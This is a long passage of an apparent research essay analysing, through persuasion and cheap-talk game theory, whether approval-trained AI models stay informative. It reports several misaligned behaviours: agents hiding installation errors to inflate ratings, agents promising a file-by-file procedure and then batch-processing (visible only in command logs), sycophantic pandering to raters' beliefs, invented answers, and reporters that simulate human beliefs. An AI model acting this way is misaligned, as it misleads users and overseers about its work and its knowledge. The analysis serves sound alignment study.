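With the trusting rater, training selects the policy that hides errors and so looks 1.5 points better than it is. This is deceptive inflation. With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a cover-up. Training instead selects a policy that attempts another installation, even though it will probably fail, because the log at least shows that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers true return by 3.5 points. Making raters more suspicious can therefore replace one failure with the other.

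Deceptive inflation works only on a rater who doesn't know the policy, so it isn't persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense. A rater who knew that the agent always attempts the installation would be certain that a silent log meant failure and value it at −5, so the agent would no longer benefit from hiding the failure. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true returns are equal for an ideal reasoner who knows the policy and how the environment works, but they regard such a rater as unrealistic.

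They also tested a repair, in which training accounts for what raters can see and what they believe. In simulations of four cases, ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy. The repaired version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed with the trusting rater above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no one can tell from the ratings whether raters value the two kinds of success equally.

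### Agents that agree and then do something else

Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF produced misleading behaviour when evaluators had limited time. More recently, *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether agents do what they promise. In a typical test, the user asked an agent to open each of fifty files individually. The agent agreed, then processed all fifty with one command. This was visible in the log of its commands but not in its text.

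Shin tested six models, all released in 2025 or earlier. In 60 sessions without added emphasis in the prompt, none of the models followed the procedure. Nine people then judged a set of sessions from the text alone, and the majority recognised none of the 15 in which the agent had complied. Language model judges did somewhat better, classifying 40% to 53% of sessions correctly on average, compared with about a third for random guessing. The text therefore contained a little evidence of what the agents had done.

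Shin blames a training reward that depends on the text and not on the commands. Differences between tasks fit this explanation. Agents complied 97% of the time when asked to record reasons for their decisions, which raters can read and appreciate, but only 4% of the time when asked to mask personal data before an analysis.

The explanation remains untested, because Shin didn't compare models trained with and without a reward for following the procedure. Shin's theorem shows that a reward based only on text can't distinguish two policies that write the same text but act differently. Such a reward therefore doesn't favour compliance, but it doesn't by itself favour shortcuts either. The habit was also easy to change in Claude Sonnet 4, whose compliance rose from 0% to 100% when it was explicitly ordered not to read files in a batch. GPT-4o's compliance stayed at 0% under the same order.

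### Whether training commits a model to a rule

The argument for treating a trained model as a committed speaker is that developers fix its parameters at release, before users meet it, so it can't change its policy to persuade a particular user. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider commitment a reasonable approximation when a rating agency adopts a scoring procedure for hospitals, and a released model that scores business plans is similar.

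Shin also prefers persuasion to babbling as a description of RLHF, arguing that training shapes the text to produce beliefs that earn reward. But Shin's most striking result doesn't fit persuasion well. In the ten sessions without added emphasis, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure every time and never followed it. A promise made regardless of what the agent will do carries no information. In the persuasion model, a message has to be true often enough to be worth acting on. Shin's agents look more like babbling speakers whose listeners haven't yet noticed that the messages are uninformative.

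Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark on the grounds that language models give advice after seeing the input and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. Speaking after seeing the input doesn't rule out persuasion, since the prosecutor's investigation also produces its result by examining a particular defendant. The lack of verification is a more serious obstacle, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the listener observes which rule the speaker chose. A user of a language model sees answers to a few prompts, and the developer may replace the model next month. Babichenko and colleagues also consider it unreasonable in many settings to assume that a speaker can commit credibly.

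Calvano and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a fixed rule need not be the one a committed speaker would have chosen. They argue that their learning algorithm can only implement cheap talk. It learns the payoffs of messages by occasionally sending one at random. The listener can't tell that this is an experiment and responds as usual. The algorithm therefore learns the payoff of a false message while listeners still trust the message, and never compares this with the payoff after they have adjusted. It also scores each state separately, so it doesn't account for how using a message in one state changes its meaning in all the others.

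Suppose a model advising the cautious user has reached the persuasive rule, answering yes to every sound plan and to a third of the unsound ones. If the model then says yes to one more unsound plan during training, the user still trusts the answer and launches, so the answer earns approval and becomes more likely. A committed speaker would hold back, because this user would never launch on a yes that is less than 75% reliable. The model in training goes past that point and gets no signal that it has done so until users stop listening. This kind of training would therefore not settle on the rule that is best for a committed speaker.

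If developers don't update the reward model during RLHF, it can't learn to discount exaggeration. Exaggeration therefore continues to earn full reward until the penalty for diverging from the original model outweighs that reward. This makes the persuasive rule even harder to reach within a single training run.

Commitment can still arise when developers choose between finished models. Suppose a developer releases two versions, waits until users have learned how far to trust each, and keeps the one whose advice they follow more often. This developer compares whole rules, including the loss of trust that exaggeration causes, and would prefer the persuasive rule to a more generous one that users ignore. A developer who compares the versions on immediate ratings of single answers would miss that loss. How well the persuasion model fits therefore depends on how long developers wait before they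 count approval, and none of these works measures this wait for a commercial model.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's calculation also limits what a speaker can achieve without commitment. They prove that a speaker gains at least as much from persuasion as from any other form of communication with a rational listener who knows how the speaker behaves. So no speaker, committed or not, could get a rational, cautious user who knows how it behaves to launch more than two thirds of plans. If cautious users launch more than that on a model's advice, they are trusting it more than its record justifies.

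## The view that learned communication stays informative

If training never brings a policy to an equilibrium, how much its statements convey depends on what happens during training. Calvano and colleagues studied this possibility by making a trial-and-error learner the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's game. When the learner's interests match the listener's, it learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling. When their interests differed, its language stayed informative in their simulations but never settled.

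### How the learning speaker works

The state takes one of K evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the speaker has K messages with no meaning fixed in advance. The speaker is just a table with one entry for each pair of state and message, so with 21 states it has 441 entries. The entry Q(x, m) is a running estimate of the payoff from sending message m in state x. After each round, the algorithm updates the one entry it has just used:

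new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff received

In the simulations α is 0.05, so each payoff moves the entry 5% of the way toward the latest result. This method, called Q-learning, is a standard starting point in reinforcement learning.

The speaker chooses messages at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ). This is the same exponential form as the idealised RLHF solution, but without an original model to stay close to. The temperature τ starts high, which makes all messages about equally likely, then falls until the speaker nearly always sends the message with the highest entry. The speaker always keeps a small chance of sending a completely random message, one in a thousand in the simulations.

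The listener is much more capable than the speaker. It always knows the speaker's current rule, and after each message it estimates the state as the average of the states in which the speaker now sends that message. Such a listener reading reviews of business plans would know exactly which mix of plans is currently called "promising". The listener doesn't try to influence what the speaker learns, because it is one of a great many listeners. Calvano and colleagues show that their theorems also hold for a listener that has to learn the rule, as long as it eventually learns much faster than the speaker.

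### Why babbling doesn't last

Even when the two sides want the same thing, a small random change in the speaker's messages is enough to upset the babbling equilibrium. Suppose plans are worth 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the speaker picks between messages A and B by tossing a coin. The reader estimates 0.5 after either message. If the speaker happens to start sending A for 60% of the best plans, and still tosses a coin for the others, the reader estimates 0.53 after A and 0.46 after B.

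Write a_A and a_B for these two estimates. With no bias, the extra payoff from sending A instead of B in state x is

(a_A − a_B) × (2x − a_A − a_B)

The difference in payoff is about +0.067 for the best plans and −0.067 for the worst, so learning makes A more common for the best plans and rarer for the worst. The two estimates then move further apart, which increases the size of both differences in payoff, and what began as an accidental pattern in the use of A becomes a code.

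Calvano and colleagues prove that, with no bias, a language can survive this process only if it meets three conditions:

- Each message covers an unbroken run of states.
- The middle state shares its message with no other state. A message that the speaker hardly ever uses leaves the listener's estimate at the average, which is exactly right for a middling plan, so the speaker learns to use it there.
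- Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. Otherwise a plan at the edge of the larger group would do better with the smaller group's message.

These conditions limit how uninformative a stable language can be. With 21 states, the worst case gives the middle state its own message and divides the states on each side into groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest groups at the extremes. The listener's squared error is then about 2% of what it would be with no message, so communication always delivers at least 98% of the surplus, the improvement over silence that full honesty would bring. This minimum gets closer to 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the speaker ended with between 98.0% and 99.5% of the surplus.

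No run reached 100%, even among those that began with full honesty, because of the random messages. A listener who knows that any message might be an experiment shifts its estimates toward the average. The speaker learns to exaggerate to compensate, and ends up using the same messages for the most extreme states. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the speaker nearly always reached full honesty.

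### How a bias keeps the language moving

If the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be b too high, the extra payoff from sending A instead of B becomes

(a_A − a_B) × (2x + 2b − a_A − a_B)

In every state, the bias adds the same amount, 2b(a_A − a_B), to the speaker's incentive to send the more flattering message. The total incentive is still stronger for better plans, so babbling is unstable with a bias too.

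Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can't settle on any equilibrium of the cheap-talk game once the speaker's bias, b, exceeds half the gap between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states. The Crawford–Sobel intervals break down because the equilibrium leaves some messages unused. Suppose b = 0.2 and the speaker uses only two reviews, which leave readers with estimates of 0.05 and 0.55. The speaker still sends its other messages occasionally, at random, so a reader who sees one learns nothing from it and estimates 0.5. The speaker wants that estimate for a plan worth 0.3, so it learns to send one of the spare messages for such plans.

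In the simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, plans above some quality cutoff shared one or a few stable messages. Below the cutoff, messages came close to revealing each plan's exact quality, but their meanings kept shifting in a cycle that Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator". The speaker kept learning to give each plan the message that belonged to a slightly better one. Eventually the message that had marked the worst plans fell out of use, so readers took it to mean "average". The speaker then moved middling plans to that message, which separated them from the weaker plans that had been sharing their old one.

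Both the speaker and the listener did better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. The cycling language therefore recovers part of what a biased speaker loses by being unable to commit to honesty. The comparison uses the policy at the end of each run and averages the results over 1,000 runs, so it measures how informative the language is at a single moment. This measure suits a released language model, which is also one fixed policy taken from a longer process of change.

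Lowering the temperature slowly helps the speaker learn to be fully honest when its interests match the listener's, but eventually lowers the speaker's payoff when they don't. A developer who doesn't know whether approval matches the user's interests therefore can't choose a temperature schedule that is best in both cases.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* finds a similar pattern in equilibrium. It assumes that the speaker's cost is lowest for telling the truth and that each further step away from the truth adds more cost than the last. Speakers in low states then reveal the state, while those in different high states send the same messages. The RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model might work a little like this cost if the original model described plans accurately, but the penalty applies to improbable text, whether or not it is false. Calvano and colleagues also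 tried a small cost for departing from a message's literal meaning. The same learning patterns appeared, and the speaker came to use messages in their literal sense.

### When the listener also has to learn

Some of this success may be due to the ideal listener. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) replaced that listener with a second Q-learner, which learns how to respond to each message only from its own payoffs. Their main version has six states, six messages and eleven possible actions, and they ran it 1,000 times at each bias from 0 to 0.5.

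These pairs nearly always settled on an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. At smaller biases, they did less well than they could have. Full honesty is an equilibrium up to about 0.1 on this grid, but the pairs played it only when the bias was almost zero. Above about 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium.

The results support Garrido-Merchán's argument that a wide channel doesn't make two agents with partly conflicting rewards communicate in fine detail, because the conflict determines how fine their categories can be. When Condorelli and Furlan increased the number of available messages from six to nine, the speaker learned to avoid the redundant ones.

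The difference between the two listeners probably explains why one speaker settles and the other doesn't. An ideal listener immediately interprets a message the speaker has stopped using as "average", which gives the speaker a reason to use it again. A listener that learns from payoffs keeps responding to such a message the way it last learned to, so the speaker may never get that reason.

Learning therefore avoids babbling in both sets of simulations as long as an informative equilibrium exists. The simulations leave a gap at the biases where the silence view's claim is strongest. Calvano and colleagues ran none at b = 0.25 or above. Their theorem shows that the language keeps changing there, but a changing language could still carry very little information. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) offers some evidence from a different model of how signals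 evolve, in which the amount of common interest strongly predicted how much information the signals carried. Substantial information survived with almost no common interest only in rare cases.

Messages can also have negative decision value for a listener that is still learning the speaker's rule. When Condorelli and Furlan made low states more common than high ones, the listener earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, and the speaker earned more. They have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that ties between the listener's best actions play a part. A rational listener who already knew the speaker's rule could not lose in this way.

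Experiments with people give mixed support to the idea that communication is more informative than equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that speakers revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows and that listeners relied on them more. As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the two sides' interests diverged. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, tested two competing speakers whose preferences were private. These speakers also revealed too much at first, exaggerating less than would have benefited them. Over time they exaggerated more and communication broke down. The high informativeness seen early on may therefore disappear as people gain experience.

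### Language models that know their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues made 39,569 calls to eight language models, using prompts that stated the models' bias. The table compares the models' ordinary messages with the best equilibrium. The measure is normalised mutual information, which here is how much a message reduces the uncertainty about which of twenty equal bands contains the state, as a share of the original uncertainty. The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the output format in 16% of its calls.

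| Bias b | Language models | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The models' messages became less informative as the bias b rose, but they stayed far more informative than equilibrium messages. The numbers the models announced were close to the state plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of them were within 0.002 of that sum, so a reader who knew the bias could recover the state.

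The researchers then told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, to test whether they could play it. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could do so at least some of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, followed by GPT-5.5, which stated a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages, depending on the bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64% of theirs. The four non-reasoning models never stated a correct interval.

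A second test gave the models a false number of intervals, two more than any equilibrium at that bias can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. This suggests that Gemini could sometimes work out the equilibrium itself, while GPT-5.5 may only have been applying a known formula to the number in the prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the formula is probably in the models' training data.

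An error in the simulated listener nearly changed these results. The original program estimated the state from the first number in each message. That worked for bare numbers, but the hint changed how the models wrote. The program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and treated both numbers as being on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it as using two intervals, with a normalised information of 0.17. After the researchers changed the listener to read intervals, normalised information rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also checked the wording of the messages directly, without a fitted listener.

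A different listener used only sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It couldn't recover the value of a written number and mistook near-complete honesty for near-babbling. Estimates of how much information a model's statements carry therefore depend on the listener, and a poor listener can make informative statements look uninformative.

### How far this carries over to approval training

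In this experiment the models read their bias in the prompt. A bias learned from approval isn't stated anywhere, so neither the model nor the user knows its size, and it may vary from one prompt to the next. Variation alone wouldn't necessarily do much harm. Suppose a reviewer adds nothing to half its scores and 0.24 to the other half, and readers can't tell which is which. If they subtract the average of 0.12, they are off by 0.12 every time, for a squared error of 0.0144. The best equilibrium at b = 0.12 leaves a squared error of 0.0352. The offset would need a standard deviation of about 0.19 before these readers' error was that large.

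A more serious objection is that nobody trained the models on this game, and vagueness would not have helped them in it. In 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, hinting at the equilibrium increased the model's own loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their study doesn't show what models would do where vagueness helps them. Training that rewarded vagueness might make the models less likely to report numbers that a reader can decode, much as Minozzi and Woon's speakers came to exaggerate more.

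The speaker in Calvano and colleagues' work learns from rewards, but it stores what it learns in a table of separate entries. They acknowledge that this raises doubts about how far the results extend, and they chose the table because it is easy to analyse and more sophisticated methods build on it. In a language model, the same parameters produce every answer, so a reward for inflating one review may inflate the others as well. Readers lose little if all scores rise by the same amount, but they may be unable to tell good plans from bad ones if the model learns to praise everything. However, a language model starts with words whose meanings people already share, so it doesn't have to develop a code from meaningless messages.

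The assumption most at odds with RLHF is that the listener keeps up with the speaker. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication would become less informative if the listener adapted more slowly, because the speaker would be learning to influence responses that had already changed, and would overcorrect. The cycles might then grow wider or collapse into babbling. They haven't tested this, but a rough calculation shows how it could happen when developers train a model against a reward model that they update only between runs.

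Let b = 0.12, and suppose the first reward model reflects raters who take scores at face value. A policy that fully optimises against it adds 0.12 to every score. Plans above 0.88 all get the top score, and the rest remain distinguishable. Raters then learn to subtract 0.12, developers fit a new reward model, and the next policy adds 0.24. Now roughly the best quarter of plans get the top score. One round of training against an outdated reward model loses little information, but each further round loses more.

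The penalty for moving away from the original model would slow this process, since each run would move the policy only part of the way. Smaller, more frequent updates would also come closer to the conditions of Calvano and colleagues' theorems, if the feedback came from people who had already adjusted to the model's current behavior.

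## Whether rewarding apparent accuracy brings conformity or truth

So far, raters have approved untrue answers because they wanted something other than the truth, such as a generous score. Suppose instead that raters want only the truth and prefer whichever answer seems most accurate. They still can't check a business plan's quality, so they compare each answer with what they already believe. A model can then earn approval by *pandering*, or shifting an answer toward what the listener already believes or finds plausible.

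### Pay for agreeing with the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their firm evaluates them subjectively. The incentive arises because the firm needs to get workers to put in effort, even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy agreement.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number X and has a rough estimate of it, B. A worker can produce a better estimate, S, by working hard. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to B. This encourages effort, because careful work brings S closer to X and so, on average, closer to B. But it also rewards the worker for finding out what the boss thinks.

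Suppose the worker has a hint, H, of the boss's opinion. Let S and B be estimates of X with error variances σ_S² and σ_B², and let H be an estimate of B with error variance σ_H². If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the worker knows nothing else about X, Bayes' rule gives the report that comes closest to B on average:

report = S + w(H − S), where w = (σ_S² + σ_B²) / (σ_S² + σ_B² + σ_H²)

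An honest worker would also move a little toward the hint, because the boss's opinion is evidence about X, but would give it a weight of only σ_S² divided by the same denominator. The rest of w, σ_B² divided by that denominator, is conformity. This part grows with the boss's own error, so reports are most distorted when the boss most needs correcting.

In the business plan example, suppose a model estimates the plan's value at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. From the wording of the prompt, it infers that the rater values the plan at 0.7, and this inference also has a standard error of 0.1. The rater's own estimate of the plan's value has a standard error of 0.2. The honest answer is 0.45, but the answer that earns the most approval is 0.65.

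A reader who saw the same hint and knew w could work back from 0.65 to the model's own estimate of 0.4, but this correction multiplies any other error by six. If the model rounds its score to the nearest 0.1, a rounding error of 0.05 becomes an error of 0.3. As the hint becomes exact, w approaches 1 and the report just repeats the rater's opinion.

The Overcoming Bias post points out that a boss in this model of yes-men should hide their opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses of yes-men tend to make their views clear. A user who states an opinion in the prompt and then rates the answer is like a boss who speaks first. Hiding raters' views from the language model would weaken its incentive to conform, but only if those views differ from one rater to the next, because the language model can learn widely shared beliefs from the comparisons themselves.

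Conformity also depends on how the boss pays. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied to Prendergast in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimal contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. In the example above, the boss could ask for S and H separately, combine them with the formula, and pay based on how close the result is to B. The worker would then lose nothing by reporting both honestly. A rater who only marks which answer is better doesn't reward the model for reporting the two separately.

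Paying for research can also distort advice in other directions. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found that an adviser who needs an incentive to do research will want to overstate the findings for expensive projects and understate them for cheap ones.

### Experts judged after the event

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that conformity usually persists even when the evaluator eventually learns the truth. In their model, an expert receives a private signal about the state and makes a report. The evaluator later sees the true state, compares it with the report, and updates its belief about the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that belief.

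In their simplest example, the state and the signal each take two values. An expert of ability t gets a correct signal with probability (1 + t)/2, and neither side knows t. Let E[t] be its average and let q be the prior probability of one of the states. Honest reporting is an equilibrium only if

(1 − E[t])/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E[t])/2

This means the prior mustn't be more confident than the expert's signal is accurate. Suppose 80% of plans are sound and the expert's signal is right 70% of the time. After a signal that a plan is unsound, the plan is still 63% likely to be sound. The expert is therefore more likely to be proved right by answering "sound" and gives that answer whatever the signal was, so babbling is the only equilibrium.

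The expert's signal would still have been useful, but rewarding the expert for being right removes the warning that would have prevented the worst mistakes. The cautious user from earlier, whose threshold is 75%, would launch at 80% and hold back at 63%. If a gain counts as 1 and a loss as 3, this user earns 0.2 on average by launching every plan and would earn 0.38 by following honest signals.

When signals vary continuously, the expert can shade a report slightly, which makes honesty harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full truth-telling is then impossible for generic prior beliefs and payoffs, so an arbitrarily small change would break any case in which it works. In their main examples, the expert shifts the report toward what the evaluator expected, because extreme signals look like the product of bad information.

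Suppose the prior and the expert's updated belief are both normally distributed, and the evaluator trusts the expert to report the raw signal. The expert then does best by reporting the updated estimate instead. For example, if the evaluator expects 0.5, the signal is 0.9, and the two are equally reliable, the expert claims a signal of 0.7. An evaluator who learns this habit will read 0.7 as a signal of 0.9, so the expert has to say 0.6 to be credited with a signal of 0.7. Each time the evaluator corrects for the shading, the expert shades more, just as discounting led to more exaggeration in Crawford and Sobel's model, except that here the reports collapse toward 0.5.

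The expert can still credibly say whether the signal is above or below the prior mean. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) describes this as transmitting the direction of the expert's information but not its intensity. With normal distributions, the direction alone provides 64% of the reduction in squared error that the full signal would.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also identify cases in which experts do report honestly. In one, the expert either knows the exact answer or has drawn a value at random from a continuous range. Any other answer has no chance of being right, so the expert may as well report the one they have. A model asked for an exact figure, which it either remembers or doesn't, is in nearly the same position. This kind of conformity should therefore affect judgements, such as how good a plan is, more than precise facts.

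*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory test in which people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. They also reported more truthfully when evaluators assumed that everyone was honest.

### When the truth may never come out

Most raters never find out whether the business survived. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, studied news outlets that want a reputation for quality among readers who may or may not learn the truth later. The outlets slant their reports toward what readers already believe. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) note in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that the slant is greatest when readers have little access to other sources.

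A small example with the same structure shows why later evidence matters. Suppose readers expect 70% of plans to be sound. Half of all reviewers know the truth and report it, and the other half get a signal that is right 80% of the time. An ordinary reviewer whose signal is "unsound" is 63% sure that the plan is unsound. If readers never learn the truth and assume everyone is honest, they give a reviewer who says "sound" a 53% chance of being well-informed, and one who says "unsound" a 44% chance. This reviewer does best by being honest only if readers learn the truth at least 38% of the time.

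When the truth almost never comes out, ordinary reviewers change about one in five of their "unsound" verdicts to "sound". They don't change more because the remaining "unsound" verdicts would then come mostly from well-informed reviewers, and giving one would earn a reviewer more respect. The slant is moderate only because half the reviewers are assumed to be both well informed and honest. Without such reviewers, an unwelcome verdict would never gain that extra credibility.

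### A model that reports what the rater would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the limiting case. A model controls a vault that holds a diamond, and it predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its internal workings contain information about what is really happening in the vault. The developers want a second component, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where people have watched the footage and supplied the answers.

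At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* reports what the model has worked out about the vault, while the *human simulator* reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answer whenever people judge the footage correctly, but differ when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. People labelling such a case will say the diamond is safe, so the human simulator matches their label and the direct translator doesn't. If the training data include any such mistakes, training favours the human simulator.

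A human simulator's answer depends only on what the person can already see. For someone who has watched the footage and thought it through, the answer therefore provides zero bits of information and has zero decision value. This is the yes-man's report with w equal to 1. The Alignment Research Center claims only that training on human labels doesn't rule out this outcome, not that trained models actually end up this way.

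An answer that reproduces a person's belief is worthless only to that person. A first-time founder could learn a lot from a model that reported what an experienced investor would think of a plan. The model would pass on the investor's knowledge and mistakes. It would be no help on questions where it knows more than any rater, which are the questions the Alignment Research Center cares about.

### Choosing between an informed and an uninformed speaker

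Hörner and Onuchic argue that approval can reward truth if raters compare answers and know a little about the subject. In their model, a judge hears two speakers, exactly one of whom knows the true state. Both speakers want to be chosen, and the judge wants to choose the informed one. Their main application is people comparing two chatbots, where one has the source or tool needed to answer and the other can only produce something plausible.

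Applied to the business plan, their benchmark assumes that the plan's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge has a private guess, and its error is equally likely to be any amount up to some limit, say 0.125, in either direction. A score is plausible if it lies within 0.125 of the guess. The true score is always plausible, but an invented one often isn't. When only one score is plausible, the judge knows which speaker is informed and learns the plan's exact quality.

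The difficulty arises when both scores are plausible. Suppose the uninformed speaker invents scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, as true scores are. The judge then has no reason to favour either speaker and could toss a coin. But an invented score of 0.5 will be plausible 25% of the time, and an invented score of 1 only 12.5% of the time, because the judge's guess is rarely that high. If the judge tosses a coin, the uninformed speaker therefore does best by pandering again, keeping to scores between 0.25 and 0.75, where plausibility is highest.

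The judge can remove this advantage by breaking ties toward the score further from the middle of the scale. To make the uninformed speaker indifferent between all scores, the judge must choose that speaker 92% of the time when their score of 1 is plausible, and 46% of the time when their score of 0.5 is plausible. The uninformed speaker then wins 11.5% of the time, whichever score they invent.

The informed speaker has no incentive to exaggerate, even though extreme scores are rewarded. If a plan is worth 0.9, a score of 1 will look implausible to the judge 40% of the time, while the true score never will. Hörner and Onuchic prove that telling the truth is the informed speaker's best policy in this equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium is better for the judge. Even a judge who could commit to a selection rule in advance, or make the speakers debate, would do no better.

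The judge picks the informed speaker 88.5% of the time and learns the exact quality 77% of the time. A judge whose guess could be off by up to half the scale would still pick the informed speaker two-thirds of the time.

Ottaviani and Sørensen found truth-telling impossible because their expert's payoff is tied directly to what the evaluator believes, so two speakers the evaluator considers equally credible must get the same payoff. Hörner and Onuchic's judge has to make a choice, and can use it to favour one of two equally credible speakers.

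Breaking ties correctly matters less to the judge's accuracy than one might expect. Even if a naive judge broke every tie by tossing a coin, the informed speaker would do best by telling the truth, and the judge would still pick that speaker 87.5% of the time. The main change would be that every invented score would fall between 0.25 and 0.75.

### When the uninformed speaker panders anyway

In every extension that Hörner and Onuchic study, the judge's best equilibrium still has the informed speaker telling the truth. The uninformed speaker, however, often moves toward the middle:

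- If extreme states are rare enough, the uninformed speaker avoids extreme scores altogether and copies the frequencies of true scores over the rest of the range.
- If the judge starts out favouring one speaker, that speaker panders when uninformed, but the other doesn't. With a 60% initial chance of being the informed one, the favoured speaker invents only scores between 0.17 and 0.83. Above a 67% chance, the judge chooses this speaker whenever their score is plausible.
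- If the judge's errors follow a smooth curve with no fixed limit, the uninformed speaker uses every score but overuses the middle ones.

The last case is the most realistic, and it makes the preference for extreme answers more natural. When errors are smooth, the judge rarely faces an exact tie. But uninformed speakers mostly give answers near the middle, so an unusual answer is evidence of knowledge. A judge who understands this will lean toward the more extreme score, unless their own guess is near the middle.

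Hörner and Onuchic make the testable prediction that, when chatbots don't know the answer, those with strong reputations should make up safer answers than less trusted ones do.

### Whether RLHF comparisons meet the conditions

The condition that exactly one answer is informed often fails in RLHF, because raters usually compare answers from the same model. It is most plausible when one answer draws on a successful search and the other doesn't. Hörner and Onuchic can relax the condition to allow two partly informed speakers, as long as the less informed speaker's information is a degraded copy of the other's. Their argument doesn't apply if the speakers' errors are independent, as they might be in two separate attempts to reason about a plan.

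They leave open what happens with more than two speakers, but InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers at once. They also consider a judge who weighs a single speaker against a fixed alternative, which is closer to a user giving a thumbs up. In that case, they find that an uninformed speaker sometimes overuses extreme claims.

A more basic difference is that the judge sees both answers, while a user of the finished model normally sees one. Suppose the model knows a plan's quality half the time and otherwise invents a score, and the user can't tell from the answer which it has done. The table gives the user's squared error, relative to having no answer, for three ways the model might behave when it doesn't know. The second row matches what the coin-tossing judge in the example above rewards.

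| When the model doesn't know, it | User who knows how the model behaves | User who takes scores at face value |
|---|---|---|
| invents scores spread like true ones | 75% | 100% |
| invents scores between 0.25 and 0.75 | 54% | 63% |
| admits it doesn't know | 50% | 50% |

The behaviour in the first row occurs in the judge's best equilibrium but serves this user worst. Pandering helps the user here because made-up scores stay near the average, so any score outside the middle range must be true. Admitting ignorance would help more, but a speaker who does so in front of the judge loses the comparison. Hörner and Onuchic's result therefore implies that rewarding apparent accuracy keeps a model's reports truthful when it has the answer, but also encourages it to make one up when it doesn't.

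To break ties between equally credible answers, raters would have to favour the more surprising one, whereas researchers have found that people comparing answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them. Raters could follow this rule without becoming less accurate, since it applies only to ties. But they would have to know which answers uninformed models tend to invent, and a rater who picks the answer closest to their own guess will reward pandering.

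The condition on the rater's knowledge is the most demanding. In the benchmark, the judge's guess can be very rough, but it is right on average and never rules out the truth. The thief, however, has arranged for the person watching the vault's camera to guess wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a rater's guesses have the same spread as before but are all shifted up by 0.1, and the rater doesn't know it. Away from the ends of the scale, the true score will look implausible 40% of the time, while a score that is 0.1 too high will always look plausible. Even a fully informed model will then earn more approval by matching the rater's error than by telling the truth.

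## Whether preference training amplifies agreement

When raters share a user's mistake or prefer the kinder reply, they approve of replies that agree with the user even if those replies are false. How much this changes a model's behaviour depends on what the model would have answered before preference training and on how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Shapira and colleagues derived this relationship for the idealised RLHF formula, which weights each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward).

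Suppose a user makes a false claim, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let p be the original model's probability of agreeing. Let M₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over its agreeing answers, M₀ the same average over its correcting answers, and Z the average over all its answers. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

This is a special case of a general identity. Training changes the average of any feature of the answers, such as length, by that feature's covariance with e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers, divided by Z. A feature becomes more common if it tends to appear more often in the original model's high-reward answers than in its other answers.

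Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one, and β is 1. Under the formula, training raises agreement to 40%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%, because p(1 − p) is small. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune to this effect, but that is true only while training pressure is modest. At β = 4, the same one-point difference takes the second model from 1% to 36%.

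### From raters' choices to the reward

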